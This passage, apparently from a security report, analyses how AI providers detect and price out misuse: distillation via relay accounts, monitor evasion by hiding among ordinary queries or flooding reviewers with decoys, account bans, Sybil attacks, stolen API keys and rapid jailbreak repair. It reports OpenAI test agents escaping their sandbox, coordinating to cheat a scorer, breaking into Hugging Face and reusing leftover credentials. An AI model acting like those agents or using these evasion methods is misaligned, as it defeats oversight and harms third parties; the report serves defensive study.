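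These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese firms.

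If the accusations are right, relays remove the main restraint on Khilar's hidden campaigns, since real users supply useful and natural questions without limit. If a relaying account behaves exactly like a genuine customer, then by the first proposition no monitor that sees only queries can distinguish them. Khilar didn't simulate relays, so it is unclear how closely they resemble genuine customers. A relay might be detectable if it mixes several people's conversations in one account or forwards only the most valuable requests.

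Anthropic seems to have found these campaigns partly because the accounts were not fully disguised. It says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify reseller networks, then tries to trace them to an organisation. Khilar's question is about cases where such evidence is missing. The alleged copiers wanted Claude's hidden reasoning as well as its answers. To get the reasoning, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent further requests that an ordinary user would have little reason to make.

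Other copying campaigns are easier to detect. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At the peak, each account sent an average of over 800 requests a day, and the requests contained the same fixed prompt. A provider could find a campaign like this by its volume or by the repeated prompt.

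When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Khilar proposes that providers test for such moves by slowing down a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether work on the same subject increases elsewhere in those weeks. Because the weeks are random, an attacker can't corrupt the comparison in advance.

In simulations where the suspicious group contained about half the colluders, this method caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Those that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output. But harmless teams that shared work between accounts also triggered the test 82% to 98% of the time. The test also takes twelve weeks, which is slow against a relay that sends hundreds of thousands of requests in ten days.

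### Other kinds of misuse

The barrier applies whenever a monitor has to distinguish a campaign from harmless groups, whatever the attacker's goal. Poisoned calibration can affect any monitor whose thresholds are set from recent traffic. But a monitor for dangerous requests has evidence that a monitor for copying lacks, because some requests are suspicious in themselves.

Hiding among ordinary queries hinders a decomposition attack less than it hinders copying. A copier loses useful answers when half the queries are padding, but an attacker who needs only 20 answers can bury those queries among thousands of ordinary ones and still get all 20. An allowance of 51 extra queries is far too small for most copying, but it may be enough for a decomposition attack whose pieces are as common as maths questions.

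By the same reasoning, a campaign is easier to detect when its subject is rare. If one ordinary query in a million concerned that subject, 19,680 ordinary queries would include an average of 0.02 about it, so even one or two would stand out. A monitor is therefore more likely to detect requests about an unusual pathogen than a harmful plan made up of everyday questions, provided it watches the right accounts.

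People already send other sensitive work through relays. Anthropic found a reseller account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could help make such viruses weaker or more dangerous, and Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the drafting. A monitor judging the account as a whole would have evaluated that customer's work together with everyone else's.

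Sometimes the harm lies outside the queries. Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people while advertising its matches as human. In two weeks, these characters talked with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that the operator was deceiving its customers or how it made money from them. Most of the Claude accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic says it often disrupts through general checks for account abuse.

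## Raising the price of an attempt with accounts, identity and limits

A provider can't do much about the price of a query, because its customers want cheap queries too. It has more control over the price of an account. An attacker's bill is

(queries × price per query) + (accounts × price per account),

and bans link the two parts. If a share s of queries raises a flag and the provider closes an account after B flags, an account lasts for about B/s queries. An attack with Q queries therefore needs about Q × s / B accounts.

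Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on classifiers described earlier, used 660,000 queries that cost about $330. It ran on accounts exempt from bans, so the rest of this calculation uses assumed figures. Suppose half the queries raise a flag, the provider closes an account at its 20th flag, and a new account costs $1. The attacker then needs 16,500 accounts, which cost $16,500, fifty times as much as the queries. The total cost per query rises from 0.05 cents to about 2.5 cents.

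| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,300 | $330 | $3,300 | $66,000 |
| 20 | 16,500 | $1,650 | $16,500 | $330,000 |
| 5 | 66,000 | $6,600 | $66,000 | $1,320,000 |

Halving the number of flags an account may collect raises an attacker's spending on accounts as much as doubling the price of each account. But honest users collect flags too. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, someone who sends 10,000 queries a year gets about five flags, so a limit of 20 would rarely affect them. The Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, and at that rate a security professional would reach 20 flags after about 300 questions.

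A provider could let flags expire, say after 30 days. In the example, an attacker could then send about 38 queries a month from each account without losing it. An attack spread over a year would need only about 1,450 accounts, so an attacker willing to wait that long could save most of the money.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Banning accounts after a certain number of flags does little to stop copying, because the queries raise few flags. In its February 2026 report on the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access.

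These services spread traffic across many accounts, on Anthropic's own platform and on other companies' clouds. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average of 670. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which works out to at least 3,400 exchanges each. Moonshot's accounts were of several types, making them harder to recognise as one operation. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. If the companies paid $20 for each of the 24,000 accounts, the accounts added 3 cents to the cost of an exchange. That is unlikely to stop a company building a competing model.

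When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The model was evidently open to accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet identified as fraudulent. A waiting period for new accounts would not have helped much against accounts that already existed.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers and tools to detect copying and coordinated accounts, and tightened its checks on the types of account that attackers had exploited most. It also shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It is now developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

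Anthropic made the attribution itself and claims high confidence in it, based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic used the report to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

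The US government has since made similar accusations. A White House memo of April 2026 alleged that campaigns based mainly in China used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies describe copying as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

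A provider can look for most of the advisory's warning signs without reading any queries, because they concern how an account behaves. CyberInsider lists new accounts that reach their usage limits at once, automated activity around the clock, accounts shared across several network addresses, and company-sized traffic from consumer subscriptions. The last sign matters because a subscription has a flat fee. Each further query costs nothing up to the usage limit, so a copier or reseller gets the most from a subscription by using all of it.

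The agencies also suggest subtly degrading the answers when a provider is confident that it has found a copier. The copier then keeps paying for less useful answers. However, the advisory reports that some campaigns used quality checks to detect altered answers. An honest customer suspected by mistake probably has no such checks and may rely on a bad answer without knowing that it was degraded. If the provider refused to answer instead, the customer would at least know that something was wrong.

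Lawfare's security columnists doubted that the government's April plan would worry the Chinese companies, which lose little beyond their accounts when a provider detects them.

### One party with many names

The problem of one party returning under new names is much older than these campaigns. In 2002, Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, studied what a computer can learn about strangers that it knows only through their messages. If no trusted authority vouches for them, the only direct proof that two names belong to different parties is a task that one party couldn't have done alone. Douceur's term for forging many identities is a Sybil attack, and four short proofs show how hard it is to prevent:

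- A party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, a party can pass them one after another with the same resources and collect any number of names.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, an attacker who has enough names to meet the required number of vouchers can admit an unlimited number of false members.
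- If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can give each group of vouchers a different name.

An AI provider is in a better position than Douceur's strangers because it is a central authority that decides whom to admit. But it has never met most of its customers, so it relies on other organisations, such as phone companies, card issuers and universities, to keep identities scarce. Douceur warned that this reliance is fragile. One storage system told machines apart by their network addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for internet addressing would have undermined that method without any change to the storage system itself.

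The second proof applies to AI accounts because customers sign up at different times. The same phone can verify one account after another unless the provider records its number. A sign-up test therefore limits an attacker only if it requires something the attacker can't reuse, such as money or an identity that can be registered only once.

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) sorts the known defences into trusted certification, resource testing, and the use of social networks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports no general solution. A provider therefore has to estimate how much each measure adds to the attacker's costs.

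### What each measure adds to the bill

Under a rate limit, a faster attack needs more accounts. With a limit of R queries per account per day, sending Q queries in T days takes at least Q/(R × T) accounts. At 100 queries a day, sending 660,000 queries in 30 days takes 220 accounts at a time. The attacker would lose far more accounts, 16,500, to bans over the same period, so the ban rule matters more against an attack that raises many flags.

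Rate limits do more against copying. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Sending that many under a limit of 100 requests per account per day would have taken about 30,000 accounts. But that limit would also block many honest developers, whose coding agents can easily send hundreds of requests a day.

The limit also has to apply to the right unit. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who had taken over a company's cloud account and kept creating and deleting service accounts inside it to escape rate limits. A limit on the company's total use would have stopped this.

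Providers often ask new customers for a phone number, a payment method and a solution to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group linked to China that tried to automate sign-up with a public script. The script supposedly registers a premium account, gets past the CAPTCHA and the text-message check, then immediately cancels the subscription. A second group used software that pools accounts with several AI providers behind one relay. Such tools bring the price of an account down towards the provider's non-refundable charges, which are zero for a free trial. Ending free trials would raise this price, but the provider would lose newcomers who want to try the product first.

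Proof of work requires customers to do computation instead of paying money. In Douceur's version, the provider sends a random number y, and the customer has to find x and z such that a hash of all three ends in n zero bits. A hash is a scrambled summary that nobody can predict without computing it, so the customer can only guess and check. Each extra bit doubles the expected work, while the provider can verify the answer in one step.

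This works badly for AI queries. If an hour of processor time costs 5 cents (an assumed price), a puzzle that adds a twentieth of a cent to each query takes 36 seconds. That would double the $330 query bill in the example, but honest users would also wait 36 seconds for every answer, or much longer on an old phone. Attackers with special hardware would pay less than 5 cents an hour, and those using stolen computers would pay nothing.

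Tiered access reserves the riskiest capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI has programmes of this kind for cybersecurity work. The provider can then filter strictly for everyone else without blocking the security professionals who trigger its filters most often. Verification also means that attackers lose more when they are detected, because they lose the use of a real name or employer along with the account.

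The weak point is admission to the tier. Anthropic found that attackers set up fraudulent accounts most often through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. The benefits of a special programme attract dishonest applicants as well as honest ones, but a provider can examine 5,000 applicants more carefully than millions of ordinary customers. It is harder to deal with an attacker who takes over the account of someone already admitted.

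### Stolen and resold access

Google and others use the term LLMjacking for running AI models through somebody else's account, at the owner's expense.

According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), Google's investigators watched a supplier of stolen keys make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The calls cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 each. The keys were used by Jet Night, a service that sold unlimited access for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

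SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that Google found prices for access ranging from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces in 2026. The range presumably reflects differences in the models and in how likely the access is to keep working. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a report by the Financial Times, puts the largest discounts at 97%, which would reduce the price of a $200 subscription to $6.

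Some sellers also replace banned accounts for free, according to LB.ua. This weakens bans against a customer who loses an account now and then, because the seller absorbs the loss. But in the example attack, the seller would have to supply 16,500 accounts for the price of one, and would surely drop the customer long before that. Bans therefore still raise the price for attackers who trigger many flags, even when they buy from a reseller.

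A spending limit helps against stolen access, but identity checks don't, because the account belongs to a genuine company that has passed them. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the calls that supplied Jet Night would have stopped after about 1% of the total. But the intruder must not be able to change the limit. In several cases, attackers used stolen keys to switch on AI services that the victim had switched off. Monitoring only the bill would miss the start of some thefts, since one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off alerts.

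SecurityBrief reports Google's finding that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Better checks would raise prices by making accounts scarcer, but so would the sharp rise in demand that Google also found, so the increase is weak evidence that defences are working. The difference in price between types of account is more informative. Jamie Collier of Google said that private accounts sell for little and company accounts for considerably more, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Company accounts come with higher limits and more trust, which a tiered system also gives to verified customers.

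### Attacks have to pay on average

A small cost per attempt can deter people who attack at scale, even when a single success would bring in a lot. Most internet users take few precautions, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by what attacks earn on average. An attacker with one victim in mind only needs to find that person's weakest point, but someone who attacks a million people has to pay for every attempt, including those that bring in nothing. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those accounts would yield.

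Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* states that an attack is profitable only if its average gain, counting failures as well as successes, exceeds its average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. If one target in 10,000 yields $10,000 and the others yield nothing, the average gain is $1 per target. An attack that costs $4 per target would lose money, even though some targets are worth 2,500 times that.

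A $1 charge per attempt would make any attack on these targets unprofitable, while an honest user who pays it once would barely notice. Herley mentions that others had proposed a small charge against spam and suggests considering it for other attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims.

An attacker could instead pick targets more carefully, but this is hard. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, they have to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Defenders can make this harder by planting decoys that look profitable.

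AI agents weaken the argument. Herley said that any attack that needs research on each victim doesn't scale, because a person had to do the research. Agents in the Cairn campaign attacked shops for roughly $4 a site in AI costs. If an agent can look up a dog's name for 50 cents, the attack with an average gain of $1 becomes profitable. An attack's average gain must still exceed its cost, but many attacks that failed this condition in 2011 may now meet it.

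Raising the price of an attempt also protects users of AI better than it protects providers. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that attacking particular targets is profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few of them. The answers of a leading AI model meet both conditions. Competition between attackers doesn't help the provider much either. *Small World* shows that attackers who pursue the same victims reduce one another's gains, but after one company copies a model, others can still copy it.

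### When the motive isn't profit

Herley's condition applies only to attackers who want money. A government, a fanatic or a bored hobbyist doesn't need the average attempt to pay for itself. The condition also stops limiting attackers who do want money if an attempt costs nothing, though Herley argues that the cost is never quite zero because setting up an attack and cashing in on it take work.

They do have budgets. With a budget M and a full price of c per attempt, including the accounts lost on the way, an attacker gets M/c attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about

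1 − e^(−pM/c).

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success (p), an attacker with $10,000 can make 20 million attempts at 0.05 cents each, and a breach is practically certain. At the 2.55 cents from the example, the same attacker can make about 392,000 attempts, and the chance of a breach falls to 32%. Raising the price therefore works against any attacker with a small budget, whatever the motive. But an attacker with $1 million can make 39 million attempts at the higher price and will almost certainly succeed.

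A higher price also does little against attacks that others can reuse. Boundary Point Jailbreaking would cost an attacker about $16,800, including accounts, but if the attacker publishes the result, others can use it for almost nothing until the provider fixes the flaw.

Only measures that money can't easily overcome still constrain a rich attacker. Some withhold permissions from the agent, and others rely on identities being scarce. If a provider admits only established security firms to a programme, the number of such firms limits the number of accounts, however many tokens the attacker can afford. The attacker then has to deceive, bribe or break into one of the firms, which takes longer and is more likely to expose the attacker than sending another query.

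### Objections to identity checks

An identity check can link everything a person asks an AI model to their legal name. People ask about illnesses, debts and crimes they have suffered, and a leak or a court order could expose those questions. To reduce this risk, an outside body could confirm that a customer is a real person who hasn't registered before, and tell the provider nothing else. The provider could then ban someone permanently without learning who they are. This mostly moves the risk to the outside body, which could leak any record it keeps linking names to accounts. If it keeps no such record, investigators may be unable to trace someone who has caused serious harm.

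Some people, such as dissidents and journalists' sources, need to stay anonymous to everyone. A provider could require identification only for dangerous capabilities and heavy use, and allow a small amount of anonymous use. But 1,100 anonymous accounts limited to 20 queries a day each could still send 660,000 queries in a month, so anonymous use would also need stricter filters and bans.

Supporters of identity checks can also argue that anonymity suffers when anyone can easily create many identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, an attacker who poses as many participants can reveal who started a connection. This is a good reason to check the machines that carry the traffic, but a much weaker reason to check the people who use them.

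Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Many people have no passport or bank card, and a $20 charge that a company would ignore may be a day's food for someone else. A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee. Honest users would get it back after some months, while the attacker in the example would forfeit $330,000 at $20 an account. But a deposit would still shut out people who can't spare $20, and anyone banned by mistake would need a quick way to appeal.

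Universities and charities could vouch for people who can't pay, though Anthropic's experience suggests that attackers would soon try the same route. Douceur's third proof points to the danger that a few false vouchers can admit any number of false members. Giving each institution a quota, and cutting it when accounts it vouched for turn out to be fraudulent, would at least keep one careless or corrupt institution from admitting thousands of false members.

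## Saturation, swarming and the speed of repair

A higher price per attempt doesn't stop an attacker with money. If attempts are still cheap enough, such an attacker can also send more suspicious requests than the defenders can check, and hide the few that matter among the rest. Human reviewers, monitoring computers and security agents billed by the token can each handle only a limited number of requests a day. Military analysts have studied this problem for over a century.

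### Swarms, numbers and salvos

In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) describe swarming as a deliberate way of striking a target from all directions. Many small units converge, strike, disperse and regroup. This works only if the units stay in close contact and act as sensors for one another, so that what one unit sees can redirect the rest.

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two ways a force's strength can depend on its numbers. If soldiers fight one against one, losses on each side are proportional, and strength grows in direct proportion to numbers. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each side loses members at a rate proportional to the other side's size, and strength grows with the square of numbers. Under this square law, a force of 2,000 can fight two equally skilled forces of 1,000, one after the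 other, and still have about 1,414 members left.

Attackers of an AI deployment don't destroy reviewers, so the square law doesn't apply directly. But a similar effect appears when a team has to close accounts by hand. Suppose an attacker has A accounts and staff close r of them a day. The last account closes after A/r days, and the accounts together get

A² / (2r)

days of use. With 100 closures a day, 1,000 accounts get 5,000 account-days and 2,000 accounts get 20,000. If software closes each account at its 20th flag, an account's life doesn't depend on how many others there are, so doubling the accounts only doubles their use.

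A model of naval combat comes closer to what happens when a defence fills up. Wayne Hughes (1995), in *A Salvo Model of Warships in Missile Combat Used to Evaluate Their Staying Power*, treats a missile attack as a single exchange:

losses = (shots fired − shots intercepted) / hits needed per loss.

Suppose a fleet can intercept 20 missiles at once and loses one ship for every two hits. It loses no ships to a salvo of 20, five to a salvo of 30 and ten to a salvo of 40, because every missile beyond the first 20 gets through.

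The curves for repeated attempts earlier in the report have no such threshold, because each attempt has its own small chance of success whatever the others do. In the salvo model, timing is decisive, because 600 missiles fired on one day would sink the fleet many times over but achieve nothing at twenty a day for a month. An attacker therefore has to concentrate attempts in a short time to overwhelm a deployment, but has to spread them out to stay hidden, so it's hard to do both with the same accounts.

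Even a full defence can be too expensive to use. Air defence analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of sending one. Public estimates put an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million, so the ratio is between 80 and 200 to one against the defender. Ukraine has responded partly with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

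The ratio for human review can be far worse. At $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50. If a suspicious-looking request costs the attacker a twentieth of a cent, the ratio is 5,000 to one. With the previous section's ban at the 20th flag and accounts at $1, each decoy costs the attacker about 5 cents, and the ratio falls to about 50 to one. If a language model can do the review for a cent, the decoy costs about five times as much as the review, and the attacker is the one overspending. (These prices are assumptions. The reviewing model also has to be good enough that its mistakes don't become the new way in.)

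### A thousand reviews a day

Suppose a team can review 1,000 flags a day. Honest users cause 800 flags and real attacks cause 20, which leaves room for 180 more. An attacker then adds decoys, which are requests that look suspicious but contain nothing harmful. This example assumes that reviewers read flags in random order, recognise every real attack they read, and discard unread flags at the end of the day.

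| Decoys a day | Total flags | Share reviewed | Real attacks nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 820 | 100% | 0 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,180 | 2,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 4,180 | 5,000 | 20% | 16 |
| 9,180 | 10,000 | 10% | 18 |

The salvo model's threshold appears at 180 decoys. Beyond it, each decoy gains the attacker less than a missile would gain an admiral, because most of the excess is harmless decoys. At 5 cents each, 9,180 decoys a day cost about $460, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company copying a model.

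Reviews slow down before the team reaches capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random around the clock, the average time from flag to decision is one day divided by the spare capacity. For a team that can review 1,000 flags a day, that is 8 minutes with 820 flags a day, 2.4 hours with 990 and a full day with 999. An attacker can therefore slow the response considerably even when the team still reviews every flag.

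The provider could block each flagged request until someone has read it. No attack would get through unread, but with 9,180 decoys, about 720 of the 800 honest requests would still be waiting at the end of the day. The attacker would then have shut out customers instead of evading reviewers, which would serve some attackers equally well.

Filtering flags with software before people read them helps much more than hiring reviewers. Suppose the software discards 95% of the decoys and 5% of the real attacks. Of the flags in the last row of the table, 459 decoys, 800 honest flags and 19 real attacks would remain. Reviewers could read 78% of these and would find about 15 attacks instead of two. A team twice the size would find four without the filter. Grouping related flags helps too, though an attacker can use a language model to vary the decoys.

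Software that sorts flags is also limited by its budget. If an attacker's decoys push the share of requests that a cross-account monitor sends to its reviewing model from 1% to 10%, the review bill rises tenfold. A provider with a fixed budget for security agents therefore has to decide in advance what happens if the money runs out partway through the day.

### What worked against floods of traffic

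Internet companies have already faced saturation in distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a server more traffic than it can handle. GitHub's *February 28th DDoS Incident Report* (Kottler, 2018) describes an attack on the code-hosting site that peaked at 1.35 terabits per second. The site was unavailable for about five minutes and unstable for another four. GitHub recovered by routing its traffic through Akamai, whose far larger network could filter out the attack.

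Akamai could afford the capacity because it shares it among many customers, few of whom are under attack at any one time. Akamai filtered out the junk traffic before it reached GitHub's servers. The developers of the software that attackers had abused to amplify their traffic then changed its default settings, which removed much of the cause.

A deployment can copy some of this defence. Rate limits and simple filters at the entrance cost almost nothing per request, and a provider can rent more computing power within minutes, but it can't hire and train reviewers that fast. The junk traffic in the GitHub attack also had a recognisable form, so a simple rule could discard it. Reviewers receive the flags that simple rules couldn't settle, including those raised by well-made decoys.

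### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented swarm attack happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and given the agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat.

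Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have wanted clues about how the scoring software worked more than the answers themselves.

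The board had the features that Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought a swarm needs. When one agent found a weakness and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped other work to use it, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. Some volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own task because the result would help the others, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

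Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that similar agents working alone would probably not have reached, but the study had no comparison group. The agents often duplicated work or got into conflicts. During the period under study, they never achieved their main aim, which was to find a general way to fool the scorer.

To the defenders, the attack looked like many failures. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The peak on the 11th resembles the converging strike of swarming theory, but it may reflect the new batches of agents that OpenAI launched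 on the 10th and 11th.

Hugging Face's defences detected the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits language models that sort security signals with connecting the evidence. But nobody had set the resulting alert as critical, so the on-call team wasn't paged immediately, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The company acknowledged that it lost valuable time as a result. It also wrote that "volume is what changes the defensive problem", which is fair, but this delay came from a wrong priority setting rather than a full queue.

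OpenAI had earlier chances. The table combines the account in OpenAI's technical report with those from Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What defenders saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI got an alert about scanning inside its research network and traced it to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI got an alert after an internal service failed, and found that agents had taken it over | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
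| 9–13 July | Hugging Face's software joined weak signals into an alert | Staff shut down the vulnerable service and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI got a new alert and then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the evaluations, shut the message board and told Hugging Face |

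Responders on 27 June had already seen agents using an improvised message board. OpenAI concedes that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this at the time. Swarms depend on communication, so closing that channel for good might have been more effective than stopping individual agents. Despite repairs in early July, agents found another way to pass notes after only a day or so of new evaluations.

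The end of the attack is harder to explain than the table suggests. Wijk and colleagues don't know why a large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. Activity had therefore fallen well before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, and a swarm that kept its coordinators might have been harder to remove.

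What the agents had learned remained usable after the attack ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access to an OpenAI system using material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. A repair is therefore incomplete if it closes the flaw but leaves such material in place.

OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary tests that the company ran itself after an embarrassing failure, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in production. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and only one agent needs to post a discovery on a shared board for all the others to learn of it.

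### Investigating at the speed of the attack

The volume also strained the investigations. Hugging Face used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days and to separate real damage from decoy activity. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked material containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

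Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits over six days to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and few victims of an attack could get that much help.

Their experience also shows the risks of automated review. The analysing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. A provider that replaces reviewers with language models to escape saturation would have the same problem, and an attacker could write decoys to exploit it.

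Defenders can use decoys as well. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation, recommends planting false identities, credentials and servers. Agents have difficulty telling these from real ones, so decoys waste the attacker's time. Because honest users have no reason to touch a decoy, a single touch is strong evidence of an attack, which saves reviewers time.

### How many breaches before a fix

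Once an attack works, the damage depends on how long it keeps working:

breaches before the fix = successes per hour × (hours to detect + hours to fix).

Suppose attackers make 50,000 attempts an hour, one in 100,000 succeeds, and the provider needs 48 hours to notice and fix the flaw. The attackers succeed once every two hours on average, or 24 times before the fix. If they instead share the first prompt that works, use it 200 times an hour and succeed half the time, they succeed 4,800 times in the same 48 hours. A fix within an hour would limit them to 100 successes.

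Ten times as many attackers produce ten times as many breaches unless the provider responds ten times faster. Saturation makes this worse because decoys slow detection. Filling the review queue most helps an attacker who already has a working jailbreak and wants to keep using it.

In break-ins, the harm per hour can also grow as the attacker advances. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A team that leaves weekend alerts until Monday morning would be too late to stop such an attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

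Fast repair also raises the attacker's costs. In the previous section's example, the search for a Boundary Point jailbreak cost about $16,800, including accounts. The attacker pays that once if the jailbreak works for a year, but about $875,000 over the year if weekly repairs force a new search each time. The attacker would pay less if a small change to the old jailbreak were enough, so the value of a repair depends on how many variants it blocks.

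### Repairing a whole class of attacks

The comparison with missiles fails here because drones and interceptors can each be used only once, while prompts and software fixes can be copied. A successful prompt can be shared with a million other attackers for free, and a single fix can protect every customer at once. The outcome then depends on whether the fix reaches customers before the prompt reaches other attackers.

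To speed up repair, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block each whole family after seeing a few examples. A language model writes many variations of each observed jailbreak, and the defence learns from those. They compared five ways of using the variations, including text patterns, added instructions and further training of an input classifier.

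Further training worked best. After one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions that differed from the training examples. The number of variations mattered, as did the quality of the model that wrote them.

The smaller figure, the 15-fold reduction, matters more when attempts are cheap. It would cut the success rate of a family of attacks from 60% to 4%, or one success in 25 tries on average. At a twentieth of a cent each, 25 tries cost little more than a cent. The repair is much more useful if the attacker also loses accounts by making those tries. The tests also started from a known example, whereas a provider first has to find one in its traffic. The models and attacks date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, though the method may not be.

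Developers have since adopted the approach. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes generating synthetic jailbreaks that resemble newly discovered ones and training new classifiers on them. Staff can also add a new threat to the classifiers' constitution and generate new examples from it.

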